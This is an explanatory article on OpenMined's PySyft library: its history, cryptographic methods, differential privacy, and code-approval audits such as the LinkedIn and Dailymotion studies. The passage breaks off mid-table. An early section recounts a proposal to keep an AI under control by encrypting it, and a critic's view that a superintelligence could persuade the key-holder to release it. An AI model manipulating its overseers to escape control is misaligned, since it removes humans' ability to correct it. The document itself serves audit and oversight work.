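# PySyft: OpenMined's Library for Analysing Data and Auditing AI Models Without Seeing Them

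## Where PySyft came from and why it turned to AI audits

PySyft is an open-source Python library for analysing data that stays on someone else's computer. Andrew Trask, a machine-learning researcher, started it in 2017 with OpenMined, a volunteer community that has since become a nonprofit foundation. A user writes a program, sends it to the organisation that holds the data, and gets back only the result. OpenMined calls this remote data science. National statistical offices have tried it on their records, but OpenMined now works mainly towards outside audits of AI systems.

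OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, published in June 2023, contains a worked example. A company, the data owner, runs GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and keeps a log of users' prompts and the model's answers. An outside researcher, the evaluator, wants to know how toxic the answers are. The company puts the log on a PySyft server together with mock data, a table with the same size and columns but invented values. The researcher uses the mock data to write a short program that runs each answer through a hate-speech classifier, then submits the program to the company. Someone at the company reads the code, runs it on the real log and releases the scores, so the researcher never opens the log.

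### From encrypted neural networks to remote data science

The project grew out of a March 2017 blog post on a different problem, how to keep a very capable AI under human control. Trask, writing as iamtrask (2017), proposed encrypting the AI itself with homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on numbers that nobody can read without a secret key. A neural network mostly adds and multiplies, and both operations work directly on encrypted numbers. Other functions have to be approximated. For the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, Trask used the first few terms of a Taylor series, a sum of powers that approximates the function. The network learns from unencrypted data, but its weights (the numbers it learns) and its predictions stay encrypted. Whoever holds the key decides whether to decrypt a single prediction or the whole network.

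Trask gave two small demonstrations, a network for a two-input logic problem and one that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. He chose an encryption scheme for its simplicity and warned that it was possibly less secure than the alternatives. A commenter on the forum LessWrong liked the demonstration in *Building Safe A.I* but rejected it as an answer to the control problem, arguing that a superintelligence could probably persuade the person with the key to let it out. Trask's next essay moved from controlling AI to protecting people's data. *Safe crime detection* (Trask, 2017), published that June, proposed surveillance that would invade only the privacy of criminals, with a spam filter as the prototype.

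The PySyft repository dates from 18 July 2017, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. An early copy on GitHub is still titled *Homomorphically Encrypted Deep Learning Library*. In *Why OpenMined is Becoming a Role Model for Open-Source Projects*, Sun Yin (2017) counted 1,259 members in OpenMined's Slack chat and 58 contributors across 19 repositories by October. At the time, OpenMined also planned to use a blockchain to decentralise data ownership. For an early hackathon in Munich, New York, Toronto and other cities, it asked volunteers to install Unity, a game engine, beforehand.

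The community grew to over 3,000 people by October 2018, according to O'Reilly's *Andrew Trask* (2018), and to over 11,000 in 2021, according to Google Summer of Code's *Lowering the barrier of entry to privacy preserving technology* (2021). These figures include everyone in the online community, most of whom never wrote code for PySyft. The team behind the deep-learning framework PyTorch gave $250,000 for paid fellowships.

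Teaching took up much of these years. In May 2019 Udacity (2019) announced Secure and Private AI, a free course built with Trask. Facebook funded 5,000 supported places and 300 further scholarships, but anyone could take the course without a supported place, so the 5,000 is not an enrolment figure. OpenMined's *Announcing the Private AI Series* describes a larger programme that followed, with four free courses: Privacy and Society, Foundations of Private Computation, Federated Learning Across Enterprises, and Federated Learning on Mobile. The partners were PyTorch, Facebook AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford and a United Nations working group on big data. PyTorch paid $600,000 for the series, according to the trade publication Analytics Drift. The first class began in January 2021, after the announcements were published, and they include no enrolment figures. According to the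 plan Facebook AI (2020) published, the third course would teach students to search, clean and analyse data they could not see, which is close to what PySyft does today.

OpenMined's *for AI Auditors* dates the organisation's work on outside access to AI systems from 2020. Its first large commission grew out of the response to a terrorist attack in March 2019, when a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the killings on Facebook. Governments and technology companies then joined the Christchurch Call, pledging to remove terrorist content from the internet and to examine whether the companies' algorithms steered users towards it. The companies were wary of letting outsiders study those algorithms, because the necessary data included personal information and trade secrets. In September 2022 New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter agreed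 to fund tools for such studies and chose OpenMined to build them, according to *OpenMined*, the project's entry in a UK government collection of AI assurance techniques. The first studies looked at the recommender systems of LinkedIn and the French video site Dailymotion.

### The redesigns

OpenMined has rebuilt PySyft several times. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, OpenMined's account of its 2026 work with Google DeepMind, attributes much of this to practical problems that academic research had mostly overlooked. These problems are that an organisation will not open a new hole in its firewall for a research project, that two partners need to work together even though they update their software at different times, and that someone has to write a program for a file whose contents they may not know.

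The later dates in the timeline come from release records: OpenMined's *Releases* for the 0.8 series and SourceForge (2025) for version 0.9.5.

| Date | Form of the software | Reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Library for encrypted neural networks | Keep a model unreadable without a key | Ecosyste.ms, iamtrask |
| By May 2019 | Extension of PyTorch with federated learning (training where the data sits) and encrypted computation | Train models on private data spread over many machines | Udacity |
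| 2021 | Work on support for NumPy, pandas and scikit-learn, the usual Python tools for statistics | Let analysts use familiar tools on data they do not own | Google Summer of Code |
| June 2023 | "Domain" server with mock data and code requests | Admit questions that a ready-made interface does not foresee | OpenMined |
| April 2024, 0.8.7 betas | Syncing of jobs and private objects between servers | Keep real data on an isolated machine | OpenMined |
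| February 2025, 0.9.5 | Server under the new name "Datasite" | Offer data for study at a fixed address, much as a website offers pages | SourceForge, Ecosyste.ms |
| 2026 | Joint control of confidential code and files inside secure enclaves, processors that shield their memory from the machine's operator | Keep a company's model and an evaluator's test questions secret from each other | OpenMined |

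The syncing work of 2024 fits a setup that OpenMined recommends to its most cautious users. Its product page, *PySyft*, describes an "air gap" between the server that researchers can reach and the one that holds the data, with an employee who carries approved items across. For 2026, OpenMined gives no version number or list of changes since 0.9, but it does report a change in how PySyft was used. In 2024 Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute had tried PySyft with enclaves on public material only, whereas the 2026 evaluation involved a proprietary Gemini model and unreleased prompts.

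### Adoption

In May 2025, Ecosyste.ms recorded 9,673 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users) for the PySyft repository, 1,995 copies, and 23,297 commits by 539 people. OpenMined reports over 400 contributors.

Evidence on who uses the software is weaker, because most of it comes from OpenMined. OpenMined lists Microsoft, Dailymotion, the US Census Bureau, the statistical offices of Italy and Canada, the United Nations Statistics Division, and Reddit's programme for outside researchers. It describes the statistical offices' joint project as a demonstration of how analysis across borders could work, which is not the same as routine use. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *PySyft* gives a longer list of users, including the statistical institutes of Brazil and Uruguay, but marks it as self-reported. The alliance keeps a register of open technology it considers publicly beneficial, and admitted PySyft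 on 14 April 2025 after a review. Some partners have published their own accounts. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, has described a demonstration with OpenMined in which evaluators queried a non-public training dataset.

### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) set out the theory behind PySyft's present design. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, fixed in advance, about who should know what, when, and what they may do with it. The aim is much older than computers. A secret ballot yields a total without revealing how anyone voted, and a sniffer dog can clear a suitcase without anyone seeing what is in it.

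Trask and colleagues name three obstacles. The copy problem is that anyone who receives a piece of information can use it however they like, limited only by the threat of legal or social punishment. The bundling problem is that one fact often can't be shared convincingly without revealing others. For example, a doorman needs to know only that a guest is old enough, but he reads the whole driving licence because a birth date cut out of the card would not be credible. The recursive oversight problem is that a trusted inspector can get round the first two problems but then knows more than anyone else, so someone has to watch the inspector.

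Their framework divides the task into five parts. Suppose that an evaluator asks how often a chatbot gives its users toxic answers.

Input privacy is the ability to process information without seeing it. For example, an evaluator's program can count the toxic answers in a company's chat log without the evaluator reading any of the conversations. Input privacy can also protect the evaluator, who can apply a confidential list of offensive phrases to the log without showing the company the list.

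Output privacy concerns what a reader can work out from the answer. A toxicity rate for all users exposes nobody, but a rate for one village on one evening might describe a single person. Differential privacy limits how much anyone can infer about an individual by adding a measured amount of random noise to the result.

Input verification gives the evaluator reason to believe the log is genuine. A digital signature might show that the log came from the chatbot the public uses and covers the agreed months. Without such a check, the company could remove the worst conversations before handing over the log.

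Output verification is evidence that the agreed program ran on that log and produced that figure. Without it, the company can report a lower rate.

Flow governance determines who can change the arrangement. The company might hold that power alone, or share it with a users' association so that neither can release a result without the other. Secure multi-party computation, a family of protocols for computing on data that several parties keep secret from one another, can enforce this shared control mathematically.

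Privacy and verification appear to conflict, since a tax inspector has to read the accounts to check them. Trask and colleagues' main claim is that cryptography weakens this conflict, because it lets an auditor confirm a property of some data and learn nothing else about it. They acknowledged that in 2020 the field still lacked general-purpose software for doing this. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) applied the framework to AI governance and stressed the benefit to small organisations, which could audit information they have no access to themselves.

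By this standard, the GPT-2 audit is incomplete. It provides some privacy, because the evaluator does not see the log and the company can inspect the result before it leaves. But the company runs the code and deposits the answer itself, so the evaluator has to trust that both the log and the answer are real. OpenMined acknowledges this about the configuration, which is the simplest of five it planned. The first three widen the range of questions an evaluator can ask, and the higher ones add verification, eventually making an audit very difficult to fake.

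The framework also doesn't specify which flows of information are good. A company could train an algorithm on encrypted browsing data, satisfy every privacy requirement and still use what it learned to manipulate people. Trask and colleagues raise this case themselves, and add that one must always ask who a flow is ideal for.

### The case for using PySyft in audits

Before PySyft, an outside auditor could take a copy of the model, work on the company's premises, or use an interface the company had designed.

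An auditor with a copy of the model can run any query on it, but the owner loses control of valuable property and perhaps of its users' data. Confidentiality agreements are hard to enforce after the fact. *OpenMined* points out that a copy also has drawbacks for the auditor, since running it may take a great deal of computing power and engineering time, and it may stop matching the version the public uses.

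Working on site keeps the data in place but limits who can do the research and when. OpenMined gives the example of the US government's statistical research centres. A researcher with special sworn status enters the building without electronics, analyses the data on a secure computer, hands the code to an analyst and goes home without results. If the project passes review, the analyst runs the code and sends the researcher the results.

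An API, or interface for programs, is cheaper and can serve many people at once. In AI auditing this is called structured access, which means controlled use of a system without possession of its weights. But the company decides in advance which questions the API can answer, and each new kind of question requires more work from its engineers. The company can therefore cite cost as a reason to decline a question it dislikes.

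The 2023 proposal keeps the server and lets the evaluator write the request. The evaluator writes code using mock data, so they can ask nearly any question answerable from the real data, and the owner decides whether to allow each piece of code as it arrives. OpenMined recommends starting with user logs because they record how a model affected real people, while people testing a model can only guess how it will be used. It compares studying logs to the late stages of a drug trial and testing models to the early stages.

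A harder problem arises when an audit needs data that the AI company does not have. A film service does not know whether its recommendations made a viewer sleep less, and a social network does not know whether a picture led a teenager to skip dinner. Other organisations may have that information, but they may not trust the AI company, the auditor or each other. The usual remedy is an intermediary they all trust, but an institution that knows enough about banking and health care to look after data from both a bank and a hospital probably has interests in one of those industries. OpenMined instead proposes a secure enclave running software that gives every contributor a veto. The proposal leaves open how such partners would find each other, how they would judge a request involving data they cannot see, and how a customer could tell that the model answering them is the one that passed the audit.

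Beers and Toner (2025) built a political argument on this technical case in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*. They accept that companies had legitimate reasons to keep researchers out, but argue that because the tools have matured, owners of AI models can no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as "conclusive excuses" for refusing access.

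When Beers and Toner wrote this in February 2025, the evidence was stronger for recommender systems than for frontier models. The Dailymotion study used the company's real data, while the enclave trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute used GPT-2 and a public set of biology questions. Beers and Toner expected that the largest models would need significant engineering work. *OpenMined*, the organisation's entry for the UK government, had made an equally broad claim, but it also warned that PySyft was not yet ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help. The 2026 evaluation has since made the argument more convincing for proprietary language models. Beers and Toner also had a connection to PySyft, as they wrote from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which OpenMined thanks among those who gave PySyft early funding and support.

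Beers and Toner caution that in every deployment up to then, the owner could reject any research question, so a company can still refuse even once the technical obstacles are gone. They therefore want legislators to protect auditors from account suspensions and lawsuits, and to require access for important research that a company would rather decline. They cite as a model the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a proposed US law that would require social media companies to share internal information with researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms and search engines to give researchers access to data, according to NTIA's *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, a report by the US telecommunications agency.

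## How PySyft computes on hidden data: secret sharing, encryption and added noise

In the GPT-2 audit, users' privacy depends on an employee reading the researcher's code before running it. OpenMined originally wanted to rely more on mathematics to protect privacy. Early versions of PySyft combined homomorphic encryption and differential privacy with secret sharing, a form of secure multi-party computation that splits each number between several computers so that no single computer can read it. Machine-learning researchers could use all three methods through commands they already knew.

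### Running a command on someone else's machine

Ryffel, Trask and colleagues (2018) described PySyft's original design in *A generic framework for privacy preserving deep learning*. The design extends PyTorch, whose basic object is the tensor, an array of numbers such as the pixels of an image or the weights of a network. PySyft intercepts each command a user gives to a tensor and passes it along a chain of objects, each of which can change how the command runs.

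When a researcher sends a tensor to a hospital's computer, which PySyft calls a worker, the numbers move to the hospital. The researcher keeps an empty tensor attached to a PointerTensor, which records who holds the numbers and where. If the researcher adds 1 to the tensor, the pointer forwards the command to the hospital, where a LocalTensor carries out PyTorch's ordinary addition. A "get" command brings the tensor back. Because "get" works on raw data as well as results, the pointer alone keeps nothing secret, and other objects in the chain have to protect the data.

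Ryffel and colleagues measured how much this machinery slowed training. They trained a small network on Boston Housing, a standard dataset for predicting house prices. Ten passes through the data took 0.22 seconds in plain PyTorch and 10.1 seconds in PySyft with simulated workers on one machine, about 46 times as long. With workers that exchanged messages over sockets, the ten passes took 14.6 seconds. They list no timing for secret sharing, so these figures mainly reflect the time spent passing commands through layers of Python.

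### Secret sharing with small numbers

Additive secret sharing uses modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 1009, the number 1009 counts as 0 and 1010 counts as 1.

To hide the number 25, its owner picks a random number, say 400, for server A and gives 634 to server B. The two shares add up to 1034, which is 25 after subtracting 1009. Neither share reveals anything about the number on its own, because it would look just as random whatever the number was. The owner of a second secret, 10, splits it into 700 and 319.

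The servers can add the secrets without communicating. Server A adds its shares and gets 1100, which wraps round to 91. Server B gets 953. Whoever receives both answers adds them and gets 1044, which wraps round to 35.

Multiplication is harder, because the product includes terms such as 400 × 319, and no server holds both numbers. The usual solution is a Beaver triple, three numbers a, b and c with a × b = c, which someone else prepares and splits between the servers in advance. Take a = 3, b = 5 and c = 15. The servers subtract a from the first secret and b from the second, and reveal only the differences, 25 − 3 = 22 and 10 − 5 = 5. The product is then

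25 × 10 = (22 + a) × (5 + b) = 22 × 5 + 22b + 5a + c = 110 + 110 + 15 + 15 = 250.

Both servers have 22 and 5, so each can compute 22b + 5a + c from its own shares. Server A also adds the 110.

| Value | Server A | Server B | Sum modulo 1009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First secret | 400 | 634 | 25 |
| Second secret | 700 | 319 | 10 |
| a | 500 | 512 | 3 |
| b | 200 | 814 | 5 |
| c | 900 | 124 | 15 |
| First secret minus a (revealed) | 909 | 122 | 22 |
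| Second secret minus b (revealed) | 500 | 514 | 5 |
| Product | 847 | 412 | 250 |

Revealing 22 and 5 is safe only if a and b are random and the servers never use them again.

This arithmetic needs whole numbers, but neural networks use decimals, so PySyft's fixed-precision encoding multiplies each decimal by a power of ten and rounds the result. With three decimal places, 2.5 becomes 2500 and 1.2 becomes 1200. Their product is 3,000,000, which the software divides by 1000 to get 3000, the code for 3.0. Real systems also need a far larger modulus than 1009, and OpenMined raised PySyft's to 2^64 in version 0.2.5. Functions that compare numbers are still awkward to compute this way. Ryffel and colleagues replaced max pooling, which picks the largest value in a patch of an image, with an average, and used an approximate sigmoid in place of ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero.

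OpenMined's *Encrypted Training with PyTorch + PySyft* uses two workers, alice and bob, and a third, the "crypto provider", which supplies the triples. *Syft 0.5* (Hall, Jay and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the computer coordinating the calculation supplies them. Either way, the participants have to trust the supplier, because anyone who knows that a is 3 and sees the revealed 22 can add them to get the secret.

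The participants also have to trust one another to do the sums correctly. Cryptographers call this assumption "honest but curious", meaning that everyone follows the protocol but may study whatever they receive. If server B reported 954 instead of 953 in the addition above, the total would be 36 and nobody would notice. Ryffel and colleagues acknowledged that their software did not check for this, and suggested attaching an authentication code to each shared value.

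### Homomorphic encryption and the companion libraries

Secret sharing requires at least two servers that do not collude, and they must exchange a lot of data. With homomorphic encryption, one party can encrypt its data, send it to a single computer and decrypt the answer that comes back. For this, PySyft used TenSEAL, an OpenMined library built on Microsoft's encryption software SEAL. Calculations with more multiplications in a row need larger encryption settings, which make messages bigger and arithmetic slower.

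Hall and colleagues tested a compromise on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One party had an image, and the other had a neural network that could identify the digit in it. The network's owner gave the first two layers to the image's owner, who ran them without encryption, then encrypted the intermediate values and sent them back for the remaining layers. Encryption increased the size of the message from 2.4 to 270 kilobytes, and the encrypted part of the calculation took 4.17 seconds. When the network's owner shared a third layer too, the message fell to 140 kilobytes and the time to 97 milliseconds. But each extra layer shared makes the model easier to steal, so a company that wants to keep its whole model secret has to accept the slowest version.

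Versions 0.2.x had included their own code for secret sharing and encryption. OpenMined rewrote PySyft from scratch for version 0.3, and by version 0.5 separate libraries did most of the privacy work:

- SyMPC handled secret sharing, and relied on Syft to carry its messages.
- TenSEAL handled homomorphic encryption.
- PyDP, a Python wrapper for Google's differential-privacy library, produced noisy statistics.
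- Opacus, the subject of Meta's *Introducing Opacus* (2020), trained PyTorch models with differential privacy.

Syft connected the libraries through a list of functions that users could call remotely. Each call sent a message to the data owner's machine, which ran the function and stored the result under the owner's control. The researcher got a pointer to it and had to request the result itself, which the owner could release by hand or through an automatic rule. In the digit experiment, TenSEAL hid the image, while Opacus limited what repeated answers could reveal about the network's training data. SyMPC could still do only basic arithmetic, and OpenMined warned in its release notes that support for the libraries was incomplete.

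### What encrypted computation cost

*A Systematic Comparison of Encrypted Machine Learning Solutions for Image Classification* (Haralampieva, Rueckert and Passerat-Palmbach, 2020) compares PySyft with three other tools. The researchers trained ordinary networks and then classified images under each form of protection. The largest network was designed to detect malaria in images of cells.

| Software | Protection | Seconds per image | Data exchanged |
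|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | None | 0.0011 | None |
| PySyft | Secret sharing | 8.26 | 38.56 MB |
| CrypTen | Secret sharing and garbled circuits (encrypted yes-or-no logic) | 0.25 | 8.29 MB |
| TF-Trusted | Secure enclave | 0.14 | Not reported |
| HE-Transformer | Homomorphic encryption | 548.94 | 56,703.68 MB |

PySyft was as accurate as plain PyTorch on all three neural networks, scoring 94.85% on the malaria images and 97.66% and 98.47% with two smaller networks for handwritten digits. But it was between about 2,200 and 7,500 times slower. It took 0.5 and 0.66 seconds per digit, while PyTorch took 0.0002 and 0.0003. The gap would probably be wider in practice, because Haralampieva and colleagues simulated PySyft's workers on one machine, with no network delay.

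Some of this slowness was due to PySyft's own inefficiency. CrypTen, a Facebook library, ran the malaria network 33 times faster, which Haralampieva and colleagues attributed to how the two libraries package and send messages. OpenMined later made CrypTen available inside PySyft, and reported that a new protocol in version 0.2.9 ran five times faster than an older one. These networks had only a few layers and were far smaller than a language model.

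### Differential privacy

Even when a calculation is encrypted, its answer can still reveal information about individuals. In an example from OpenMined's *Getting Started with Differential Privacy in PySyft*, an attacker learns how many people in a survey smoke, and then learns the total without Bob. If the second total is one lower, the attacker can tell that Bob smokes.

Differential privacy puts a limit on such inferences. Rodríguez-Barroso, Stipcich and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Learning and Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition. A randomised procedure M satisfies ε-differential privacy (ε is the Greek letter epsilon) if, for every two databases x and y that differ in one entry, and every set S of possible outputs,

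P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(y) ∈ S].

With an epsilon of 0.1, no result can be more than 1.11 times as likely with Bob's record as without it. With an epsilon of 1, the factor is 2.72. A looser version adds a small number δ to the right-hand side, so the probability of a result can exceed the original limit by up to δ.

The Laplace mechanism is the simplest way to meet the definition. It adds a random number from a distribution with a sharp peak at zero, whose spread, or scale, is

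scale = sensitivity ÷ epsilon.

Sensitivity is the most that one person can change the true answer. For a count with one row per person it is 1.

Epsilons add up over successive questions, so a data owner sets a limit on the total, called the privacy budget. If the budget is 1 and an evaluator wants ten counts, each count gets an epsilon of 0.1 and needs noise of scale 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10. The average error is 10, and about one answer in twenty is off by more than 30. Errors of this size are trivial for a count of a million, but a count of 20 could easily come out as 5 or 40, which makes it useless.

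The noise must grow if people appear in the data more than once, as they do in a chatbot's log. If one user can contribute 50 rows, removing that user can change a count by 50, so the scale must rise from 10 to 500. If the owner keeps the scale at 10, that user gets much weaker protection, because removing them can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^5, or about 148, instead of 1.11. The owner could also keep at most five rows per user, which lowers the scale to 50 but makes the count too low. In the library from OpenDP, a project for open-source differential-privacy tools, an analyst can declare the number of rows per person at the start, along with the total epsilon and the number of queries that will share it.

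Training a model with differential privacy uses the same idea. In Ryffel and colleagues' version, each worker limited the size of its gradients (the corrections that training makes to a network) and added noise before sending them. On the Pima diabetes dataset, which has only 768 rows, accuracy fell from 70.3% without privacy to 67.1% at an epsilon of 4 and 60.6% at an epsilon of 0.5. On the Boston house prices, the mean squared error rose from 23.7 to 28.6 and 29.4. OpenMined now advises against using differential privacy on small datasets.

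### The attempt at automatic budgets

If software could calculate the privacy loss from any analysis, the data owner would not need to read the code. Trask and Prakash (2021) designed such a system for PySyft in *Towards General-purpose Infrastructure for Protecting Scientific Data Under Study*. They argued that the privacy budget should belong to each person in the data. Suppose two hospitals each give a different researcher a privacy budget (epsilon) of 3, and some patients have attended both. If the researchers compare results, they could learn more about those patients than either budget permits.

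Their method records how every intermediate number depends on each person's data. The sum of 100 ages, for instance, stays in memory as a formula with 100 variables, each with a publicly known minimum and maximum. When a researcher asks to publish the result, the software adds noise with standard deviation σ and charges each person

α × L² × v² ÷ 2σ²,

where v is the size of the person's value, L is the most that the result can change per unit of that value, and α is a setting in Rényi differential privacy, a variant of the definition above that suits long series of queries. In a plain sum L is 1, so an 80-year-old pays four times as much as a 40-year-old. Trask and Prakash also proposed a simulated budget, with which researchers could plan their spending before committing to it. They acknowledged that the formulas could become very large and slow to analyse, and that the method did not yet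 cover functions with thresholds.

OpenMined built a form of this into PySyft 0.6. The owner gave each researcher a budget. The researcher then chose how much noise to accept and got the result immediately, without approval. If a query would exceed the limit for some people in the data, the software dropped them from the calculation. This can distort results, because people with unusual values tend to be dropped first. A mock-up in *Prototyping a Differential Privacy Dashboard* shows a true average age of 39.5 falling to 38.4 before any noise is added.

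In November 2021 OpenMined tested the system with volunteers who had data-science experience and rated their own knowledge of privacy at 2 out of 5 on average. *Conducting a Differential Privacy User Study*, by OpenMined's product lead at the time, reports that the volunteers learned to call the functions but struggled to choose a privacy budget or describe the data in the way the system needed. The word "budget" also misled them because it suggested an amount they could top up, when information revealed by a published result can't be taken back.

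OpenMined worked with Twitter to rebuild the engine for version 0.7 so that it could handle a billion rows. OpenMined also combined differential privacy with secret sharing to train a model, but only on XOR, a toy logic problem. With version 0.8.0, which made 0.7 obsolete, OpenMined switched to custom code, the approach used in the GPT-2 audit.

### Why these methods became optional

According to OpenMined's later tutorial, PySyft has no built-in integration for differential privacy. Researchers can add noise with any Python library, and the data owner reads their code to judge whether they have added enough. The tutorial's own example shows how difficult that judgment is. It predicts people's screen time and adds noise to their ages, assuming that one person can change an age by only one year. It also adds noise to the predictions, but returns the trained model and two error scores without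 any. The model learned from exact screen times, so the code does not provide differential privacy for the people in the data.

The UK government's entry, *OpenMined*, however, claims that PySyft enforced the privacy budget automatically in the LinkedIn and Dailymotion trials. The product lead's *Portfolio* dates that project to version 0.8.0. The trials may have used extra code that was never added to the standard library; LinkedIn's noise came from OpenDP.

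OpenMined has documented some reasons for the change. The product lead concluded from the user study that only data owners know enough about a dataset to weigh privacy against accuracy, so the tools should serve them first. According to the UK entry, manual methods let organisations get comfortable with the technology, while automatic ones offer greater scale later. There is less documentation of the reasons for encrypted computation. A November 2021 notice on OpenMined's *CrypTen Integration into PySyft* calls the old version obsolete and promises a "data centric library for use in production", but doesn't mention speed. SyMPC remained a separate project, and Ecosyste.ms records changes to it as late as August 2024.

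Even so, speed was probably a reason, since PySyft took eight seconds to classify one small image. The automatic engine could also track only the operations its developers had prepared, while an auditor may want to run any program, such as a hate-speech classifier. When one company holds all the data, it can run the auditor's code on its own machine without encrypting anything. Encrypted computation becomes useful when the auditor has secrets too, but for that case OpenMined turned to secure enclaves, which are much faster.

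## Auditing a company's data by submitting code for approval

The code-approval method that OpenMined adopted in version 0.8 depends on the company's goodwill and on the employee who reads the code.

### From mock data to result

The company first sets up a Datasite, which OpenMined's *PySyft Components* describes as a collection of servers, usually one or two, that gives outsiders responsible access to data. The company runs the Datasite in its own cloud account, and both sides use it through a Python client. The raw data never leaves the company's systems, which protects its trade secrets and the privacy of the people in the records. But the company chooses what to upload, so the evaluator has to trust that the data is genuine and complete.

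The company also provides mock data with the same columns as the real data. The evaluator uses it to write and debug ordinary Python code, so most mistakes happen away from the real records. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) allows the mock data to be invented records, an old snapshot or a few samples of the real data. A snapshot or real samples would show the evaluator some people's information, so how well people are protected depends on which the company provides.

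When the code works, the evaluator submits it with an explanation of its purpose. In the Dailymotion audit, according to Beers and Toner, the researchers proposed to study whether the site's algorithms amplified suggestive videos, and described exactly how their code would test this. The explanation helps the company judge the request, but the company also learns what the evaluator suspects before agreeing to answer. In 2025 OpenMined was working on a way for researchers to keep their code private.

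An employee then reads the code and approves it, refuses it or asks for changes. Unless the code adds noise to the result, this step is the main protection for users, and it is easy to get wrong. For example, a harmless-looking table of average viewing time by town, hour and type of phone may include groups of only one person. The reviewer would have to notice this and insist on a minimum group size.

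After approval, the code runs on the real data. The company can inspect the result before releasing it, which gives users a second layer of protection. The evaluator gets no proof that the approved code produced the result, or that the code ran on the promised data. Secure enclaves can supply the first proof through attestation, a signed report of which software ran.

### The Christchurch Call initiative

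The first large trial of this workflow came out of the response to the 2019 Christchurch attack. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2022) explain the concern behind it in *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*. A recommender system learns from what users click on but also chooses what they see, so it can reinforce its own guesses and lead people towards increasingly narrow material. Users already slightly prefer angry and divisive posts. Knott and colleagues therefore wanted to know whether recommendations move some people towards violent extremism, and argued that the best methods for finding out were available only inside the companies.

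In September 2022 Jacinda Ardern, then prime minister of New Zealand, announced the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes. The launch statement, reposted by Hearn (2022) for the American Chamber of Commerce in New Zealand as *Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes*, described a plan for about nine months of work costing US$1.5 million. OpenMined would build the software and test it on synthetic data, and trusted partners would then try it on real data. New Zealand and Microsoft funded the initiative, according to RNZ's *PM Jacinda Ardern announces initiative to research social media algorithms* (2022), and OpenMined puts Microsoft's pledge at $500,000.

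Twitter was supposed to go first, with its machine-learning ethics team letting outside partners repeat the company's published study of how its algorithm amplified content. Facebook and Google did not join. RNZ (2022) pointed out that the plan had never included Rumble or Telegram, which it considered among the most likely hosts of misinformation that helps radicalise people.

Twitter's part in the project collapsed within weeks. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and soon fired Vijaya Gadde, the executive who had spoken for Twitter at the launch, along with members of the ethics team. Luczak-Roesch (2022) wrote in *What does Elon Musk's Twitter takeover mean for the Christchurch Call?* that everyone New Zealand had planned to work with was gone, and predicted that the project would probably fail.

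That prediction seems to have been right about Twitter but wrong about the project, which went ahead at LinkedIn and Dailymotion. Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, had been looking for a second platform on which to test the software. Four outside researchers had queried both platforms by the time the first phase ended on 11 November 2023, according to *OpenMined*, the UK government's entry. Beers and Toner also list a collaboration with Twitter but describe no results from it. They may mean Twitter's earlier help with PySyft 0.7. Twitter, now X, was still a member of the Christchurch Call itself in January 2025, according to The Spinoff's *What does Mark Zuckerberg’s big pivot mean for the Christchurch Call?* (2025).

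A second phase does not appear to have taken place. Paris Peace Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025) describes a global research network that the participants would like to build in future phases. In November 2025, Wagh and colleagues were still presenting the results of the first phase.

### The LinkedIn and Dailymotion audits

Jiahao Chen, Jack Bandy, Dave Buckley and Ruchi Bhatia published the technical report on the two audits in October 2024. They were independent of the platforms, but their independence from OpenMined is less clear. Bandy had co-written OpenMined's 2023 proposal for auditing AI models, and *Private Map-Secure Reduce*, which restates the main results, lists all four as authors under OpenMined's name.

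LinkedIn provided about 70 million rows. According to OpenDP, each row recorded the top-ranked post in one user's feed during one session. LinkedIn required the researchers to add noise to their results with OpenDP's differential-privacy library, and its data managers set a privacy budget for each query. Neither OpenDP nor Wagh and colleagues give the epsilon values or say whether the budget protected individual rows or individual people, so readers cannot calculate how strong the protection was.

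Mock data was essential to the LinkedIn audit, but it also misled the researchers. It was smaller than the real dataset and followed a bell curve, whereas the real data had long tails and many outliers. Code that worked on the mock data ran into problems on the real data, and the researchers had to make repeated requests, which use up privacy budget, to learn what the real data looked like.

The researchers found that technology, finance and law were two to three times as common on LinkedIn as in US employment statistics, while manual work was rarer. Wagh and colleagues present this as evidence that the method can uncover algorithmic bias. But the imbalance may only reflect who uses LinkedIn. If lawyers post there more often than builders do, even a neutral algorithm will show more posts about law.

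Dailymotion provided 10 million records of videos that its three algorithms had recommended. Each video had a "suggestiveness score", an internal measure that combined signs of violence and sexual content. According to Wagh and colleagues, Dailymotion chose to have its data governance team approve every query by hand instead of requiring differential privacy. This conflicts with the UK government's entry, which describes automatic privacy budgets at both companies. Wagh and colleagues' own account is not entirely consistent, since they also call one of the Dailymotion calculations differentially private.

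The main algorithm, which handled 77% of traffic, recommended videos with scores across the whole range. The other two recommended only videos that scored below 0.5. Wagh and colleagues suggest that Dailymotion separated the content on purpose, perhaps to protect advertisers' brands or comply with regulations, although the pattern alone can't show the reason. Beers and Toner report that, overall, Dailymotion's algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. That conclusion depends on the company's own score, so the audit would have missed any kinds of violent video that the score missed.

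The researchers also measured how unevenly each algorithm distributed its recommendations. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every item gets the same number of recommendations and approaches 1 if a single item gets nearly all of them.

| Algorithm | Gini coefficient | Share going to the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
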